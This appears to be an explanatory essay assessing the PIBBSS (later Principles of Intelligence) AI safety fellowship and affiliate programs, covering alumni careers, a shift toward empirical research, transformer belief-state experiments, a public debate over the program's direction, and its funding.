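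It is easy to believe that 12 learned a lot, since 16 of the 20 had arrived without having encountered the technical discussions. The organizers wrote that some had since changed their research or careers, taken jobs or started helping to build the AI safety community, but didn't say how many. As side projects, one fellow was organizing a workshop on AI risk at a 2023 conference on artificial life, and three were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists. Before the program, the organizers had worried that people from such distant fields wouldn't stay with alignment. They hadn't seen this happen, but said it was largely too early to tell.

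After the 2023 program, Ammann and Nesic were "positively surprised" by how many fellows remained committed, and thought they had done better than in 2022 at bringing people into AI risk research who would not otherwise have entered it. Fellows had published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety, joined the Astra fellowship, or gone to organizations such as Apart and the Transformative Futures Institute. Others had become PIBBSS affiliates. The organizers gave no totals for these outcomes, so one person may account for several. An affiliate position is also stronger evidence of PIBBSS's confidence in a fellow than of demand from other organizations.

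The organizers also quoted a mentor who gave one fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in AI alignment. This is only one mentor's guess, but it fits the organizers' suspicion after 2022 that some of the program's value might come from attracting a few exceptional people.

More recently, *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* reported that over 73 alumni from all cohorts had gone on to government, AI safety labs, academia or independent research. The 2022 and 2023 programs had 38 fellows in total, and later ones have had around 20 each, so 73 is probably close to the number of people who had finished a fellowship by the end of 2025. A count that broad would include academics who simply returned to their universities.

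The alumni whom Principles of Intelligence features on its home page give a better idea of what can happen:

| Alumnus | Before or during the fellowship | Recent position |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kirchner | Neuroscience | Researcher at Anthropic |
| Daniel Herrmann | Philosophy, 2022 fellow | Assistant professor of philosophy at UNC Chapel Hill |
| Eleni Angelou | Studied the behavior of language models, 2023 fellow | Winter 2026 fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI |
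| Gabriel Weil | Law, 2023 fellow | Associate professor at Touro and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI |

Kirchner made the biggest change of field. According to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*, Kirchner used to study the developing visual cortex and has since contributed to research on using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones and on auditing models for hidden objectives. Kirchner credits the fellowship with an introduction to the alignment community and a foundation for working in it. But a neuroscientist who applies to spend a summer on AI alignment is already considering the move, and might have made it without the fellowship. Herrmann, a philosopher who became a philosophy professor, didn't change careers but says the fellowship still influences how they think about their work. That influence may be valuable, but it would be hard to see from job titles alone.

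Weil's case is the most persuasive of the four. Weil, then a climate lawyer, says the program "gave me my start in AI safety", and the summer project led fairly clearly to a paper and then to advising policymakers about the same proposal. Weil now sits on the organization's board, so the testimonial isn't independent, but anyone can see the change in Weil's published work.

Cases like these show that researchers from law or neuroscience can make lasting careers in AI safety after a fellowship, which the organizers did not know when they started. But they are not enough to tell how often the fellowship was the reason, especially when the organization picks which alumni to feature. A useful comparison would be the roughly 20 people PIBBSS interviewed for 2022 who did not become fellows. If many of them now work on AI safety too, the fellowship probably mattered less than the testimonials suggest.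 Even if few do, part of the difference could be because PIBBSS picked the more promising or more committed applicants.

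## How did the lessons shape the affiliate program and later strategy?

The affiliate program began as one of three tentative ideas at the end of the 2022 review. PIBBSS thought it might support people who could already do this kind of research on their own, for six months or more. The organizers also suggested an introductory course on AI risk for natural and social scientists and a range of specialist workshops. They were careful not to claim that any of the three was worth running.

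By October 2023 they had decided to try hiring affiliates. PIBBSS published a call with a deadline of 5 November and expected to take on between two and six people over the next six months. The pay was better than the fellowship's, and the organizers expected more of the researchers:

| | Fellowships in 2022 and 2023 | Affiliate program, first call |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About three months | Six months, possibly extended to 12 or more |
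| Monthly pay | $3,000 in 2022 | $5,000, or more for exceptional candidates |
| Guidance | An alignment mentor for most fellows | A contact person at PIBBSS, with calls about every two weeks |
| Required reports | Three in 2023 | One per quarter |
| Retreats | Two | About one per quarter |
| Knowledge of AI risk | Most 2022 fellows arrived with little | PIBBSS looked for a strong understanding |

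Several of these terms seem to address problems from 2022. Six months gives a researcher more time to turn an idea into something readable, higher pay competes better with an academic job, and a program without mentors isn't limited by a shortage of them. But the organizers didn't draw these connections in the call, saying only that they still valued the fellowships and saw potential in supporting longer research efforts. They also offered to support people who wanted to keep their current research posts, which could have brought back the conflicting incentives that had bothered them in 2022.

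The call for affiliates came out about four months before the 2023 review. Ammann and Nesic had their internal report from September, which applicants and donors hadn't seen. The organizers wanted to make at least two more offers in the first round but couldn't afford to. When PIBBSS asked for money to hire more affiliates, at $35,000 each for six months, a reader again complained about the missing links to research. Someone from PIBBSS replied after the 2023 review was out and admitted that this was too late.

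The first affiliates started around January 2024. The organizers described the program as an experiment that they might expand, shrink or redesign.

### Why the strategy changed

PIBBSS had five affiliates by the spring of 2024, when it advertised for new staff. The organizers wrote in the advertisement that they were putting more of their resources into research directions they found promising, and moving away from general field-building and talent programs (PIBBSS, 2024). They had dated the start of this change to the second half of 2023 in their 2023 review (PIBBSS, 2024).

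Ammann explained the change more fully in September 2024, in a comment on Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). After the first two years, Ammann "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs" and had spent a long time working out why. Many theoretical projects had seemed compelling but never led to anything useful. Ammann thought that theorists working alone can't easily tell what to do next or whether they are making progress, and that contact with experiments forces them to turn abstract ideas into predictions about a real system. Ammann still wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious theory, as long as the researchers were looking for ways to test it.

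This goes further than the organizers' complaint in 2022 about too little written output. Writing up a theory sooner doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether it is right. The new view is also slightly at odds with the organizers' assessment of the 2022 projects, in which the most theoretical areas had most consistently made valuable progress. They had judged those projects partly by research momentum, which a theoretical project can keep for years without being tested.

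Ammann proposed thinking about research in terms of "idea readiness levels", after the scale engineers use to rate how close a technology is to working. PIBBSS would take ideas at levels 1 to 3 and develop them to levels 5 to 7, when they would have some initial evidence and could attract support elsewhere. Ammann gave the work of Adam Shai, one of the first affiliates, as an example, but admitted that Shai's ideas had already been fairly mature.

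### Testing computational mechanics in transformers

Shai was an experimental neuroscientist who trained rats on simple tasks and studied how expectations affect vision. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research, Shai described being shocked by ChatGPT. Shai had assumed that intelligent behavior depended on complicated features of brains, such as feedback loops between neurons, but ChatGPT's design was far simpler.

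Shai had also long been interested in computational mechanics, a theory from physics about the limits of prediction. It starts with a process whose inner state an observer can't see. Suppose a machine emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, over and over. An observer who has seen no output considers the three positions in the cycle equally likely. After a 0, the next digit is twice as likely to be 1 as 0. After a second 0, the observer knows where the machine is in the cycle, because two zeros in a row occur only when the random digit is 0 and the cycle then restarts.

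The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, η, one for each hidden state. On seeing a symbol x, an ideal observer updates it to

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The **1** is a column of ones, which makes the denominator the total probability of seeing x.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers, the networks behind today's language models, come to track these beliefs. The researchers trained one to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's possible beliefs about this process form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers looked for this fractal in the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads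 and adds to. They used linear regression to map the stream's 64 numbers to the observer's probabilities for the three hidden states, and the fractal appeared when they plotted the results.

Regression can find a pattern that isn't there, so the team ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which means it didn't come from the network's design. A mapping fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the mapping put every point near the middle of the triangle.

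Shai and colleagues also tested whether the transformer stored more than it needed to predict the next symbol. In the machine that emits 0, 1 and a random digit, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has just seen 0 and then 1 both think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the second also knows that 0 and 1 will come after it. The researchers used a more complicated process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between an ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The team found this structure only when they combined several layers. It was missing from the final layer, where the theory says it can disappear because the network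 has to output only the next symbol.

The theory made a detailed prediction about the inside of a neural network that the experiment could easily have contradicted, so the result is much stronger than a loose analogy between physics and AI. But these processes had at most five hidden states. Shai acknowledged to AXRP that a full account of internet text would need far more dimensions than even the largest model has. Real language models must therefore compress their belief states somehow, and Shai and Riechers didn't yet know how.

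Shai and Paul Riechers, a physicist with a PhD in computational mechanics, founded the research organization Simplex in 2024 to continue the work. Founding a research group was one of the successes PIBBSS had hoped for in its first call for affiliates, and Shai credited PIBBSS with helping them both start Simplex. PIBBSS also reported, in a request for donations, that its engineering help had made Shai's experiments faster and better. Fellows on machine-learning projects had lacked this kind of support in 2022.

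PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a computer scientist who later joined its board, had got both men thinking about applying the theory to neural networks before the affiliate program began. Riechers learned much of the necessary machine learning at MATS, the other training program. Without PIBBSS the experiments might still have happened, but probably more slowly. Simplex was still operating in 2025. *Simplex Progress Report* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) described its mission as a principled science of how AI systems represent things and behave, and *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) listed it as a grantee of the Astera Institute.

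The other early affiliates produced less visible results. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, worked with Dombrowski on how lying shows up inside language models, and a workshop at a major machine-learning conference accepted their paper. Fernando Rosas, an expert on complex systems with more than 125 published articles, became an affiliate after attending a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. He had previously seen AI as a field of engineers building ever bigger models and had no idea how to enter it.

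### The argument over Kidd's grant

Ammann stepped down as director in June 2024 to join Safeguarded AI, a program at the British research funder ARIA. Lucas Teixeira took charge of research and Nesic continued to run operations. PIBBSS also set up a board that included Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and the former fellow Gabriel Weil. Ammann hadn't been planning to leave before the head of the ARIA program suggested applying, so the departure doesn't indicate what Ammann thought of the fellowships.

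Ryan Kidd's $25,000 grant that September set off a public argument about where PIBBSS was heading. Kidd valued PIBBSS for supporting "blue sky" research that would probably fail but might be critical if alignment turned out to be very hard. AI companies and other training programs were neglecting this research. Kidd also thought PIBBSS could develop "connectors", people who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Kidd estimated that connectors need 12 to 24 months of training, far longer than the fellowship and longer than an affiliate's first term.

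Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be giving up unusual basic research for mainstream interpretability. Kidd wrote that this shift might bring in more money but would be a mistake, because the field needs a home for "weird ideas".

Ammann replied that roughly 10–15% of each group of fellows should do empirical machine learning, or two or three people in a group of 20. Ammann would worry about losing something essential if the share rose above 20%. A recent mentor who worked on interpretability wanted 10–20%, with about half of those fellows on interpretability, and objected that Kidd was treating a program with some interpretability work as if it did nothing else. The mentor argued that PIBBSS might accept people whom more selective programs would reject, and that these people could bring unusual ideas to interpretability too. The mentor had also seen theorists and experimenters learn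 a lot from one another at a PIBBSS retreat.

Teixeira agreed that the central aim was still to develop new concepts without pressure for quick applications. But Teixeira preferred research with immediate feedback from today's deep-learning systems to the traditional sequence of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering. Teixeira saw these systems as only stand-ins for future AI, though arguably closer ones than brains or markets. Teixeira didn't think this preference should govern the whole fellowship.

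Adam Scholl, another reader, doubted the appeal to quick feedback. Scholl agreed that most work that founds a new field involves some kind of evidence, but couldn't imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that they relied on immediate feedback from present-day systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like them. Teixeira said it would, and explained that the objection was to the belief that researchers need a long period of philosophy before they touch any data. Teixeira thought Carnot and Shannon had surely benefited from the industrial technology of their time, but didn't discuss Darwin, who is a harder case because he worked on natural selection for about 20 years before publishing.

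Shai's research doesn't prove Teixeira right. Riechers first came across computational mechanics in about 2005, and in 2016 the physicists developing it still dismissed neural networks as unprincipled. The experiments on transformers could move quickly because other people had spent many years on the theory without any feedback from transformers. But nobody in AI safety got much use out of the theory until somebody ran those experiments. Quick feedback may be more useful for a mature theory than for one whose terms are still being defined.

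A commenter called James questioned whether the basic research would get used. James argued that AI companies are planning for gradual improvement in AI, so if it improved suddenly, the companies would already have committed to easier methods. Kidd replied that the speed of improvement mattered less than how much time was left. Kidd thought that agent foundations would be most useful if AI progress stalled, or if AI systems worked on alignment during a moratorium on superintelligence and people needed existing theory to check the systems' answers.

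### What the 2024 fellowship shows

The third fellowship, in the summer of 2024, gives some idea of whether Kidd was right to worry. Of the 12 fellows PIBBSS listed in its review, eight worked on language models or on how neural networks learn, but many of their questions were far from mainstream. Aron Vallinder studied whether language models evolve cooperation over generations, and Euan McLean looked for ways to test them for consciousness. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, did the most clearly mainstream interpretability work. He studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity down into simpler features, and found that these features often occur together instead of independently.

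The shift toward interpretability was at most partial, even if one or two other projects also count. But the organizers called diversity the program's usual strength and planned to "better balance research direction diversity" in 2025, so they seem to have thought the 2024 group had become somewhat narrow.

Some of the changes in 2024 followed from the first two programs. Ammann explicitly connected the empirical projects to disappointment with earlier research. After the success of the Prague residency, the organizers had fellows spend all three months at a shared AI safety office in London. The review lists practical advantages and more contact with other safety researchers as benefits of the move. Fellows were again more senior on average, and the organizers thought this had made the research more sophisticated and complete. They still wanted to improve technical support for experiments,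 which they had first identified as a problem in 2022.

The mentors were fairly positive. Six of the eight who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to mentor again. A majority considered mentoring more useful than their typical work, much as in 2022, but the organizers didn't give the exact number.

PIBBSS had held a closing retreat in both earlier years but dropped it because it couldn't afford one, not because of any lesson it had learned. It discovered how much fellows valued a clear ending only after dropping the retreat.

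### Funding and programs since 2025

Funding still affected what PIBBSS could do. PIBBSS asked donors for $3 million to cover 18 months, or $1.2 million for a bare-bones year. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on its admissions team, believed it usually had less than a year's funding in hand, even though its strategy could take many years to produce results.

As of January 2025, PIBBSS would have used extra donations to add fellows before affiliates, even though it had said a year earlier that it was moving away from talent programs. Cost per month doesn't explain this preference, because affiliates were slightly cheaper. By the organizers' rough figures, an extra fellow cost $30,000 for three months and an extra affiliate cost $50,000 for six.

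The largest known grants that year also went to the fellowship. According to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended three grants in April totaling $1,686,290, under its program to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $1,014,000 for general support, but $994,000 of this was a pledge to match other donations. Three of the fund's evaluators, who assessed projects on the theme of freedom, accounted for $1,002,000, while the main group of six recommended $12,000.

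By then the organization was changing its name to Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). The organizers had expected since early 2024 to rename it to suit their new direction, and the new name no longer refers to biological or social systems.

The fellowship has grown to include a winter program. For the summer of 2026, PrincInt offered fellows in London $4,000 a month and help with housing. The first winter program, in Cape Town, pays $3,000 but includes accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS (2026) also promised a closing retreat, so the organizers seem to have remembered what they learned in 2024. They did not link their decision to add a winter program to the early fellowships.

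Kidd's worry seems more justified for the organization's own research. In early 2026, PrincInt's *Principles of Intelligence is hiring* advertised jobs in an in-house interpretability division, which was hurrying to finish papers for a major machine-learning conference. Some of the work involved sparse autoencoders, one of the most mainstream topics in interpretability. PrincInt was also recruiting mathematicians for two-year posts on interpretability at the Fields Institute in Toronto. The fellowship still invites ecologists, linguists and political theorists. This arrangement is close to what Teixeira described in 2024, with a broad fellowship alongside longer research posts that reflect the staff's own judgment.

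According to PrincInt's *Affiliate Program*, as of March 2026 the program offered $6,000 to $10,000 a month and no longer required previous experience in AI safety, but PrincInt was "not actively enrolling new affiliates". It was still looking for a fellowship director to supervise both fellows and affiliates, so it may have kept some existing affiliates or hoped to take on more.
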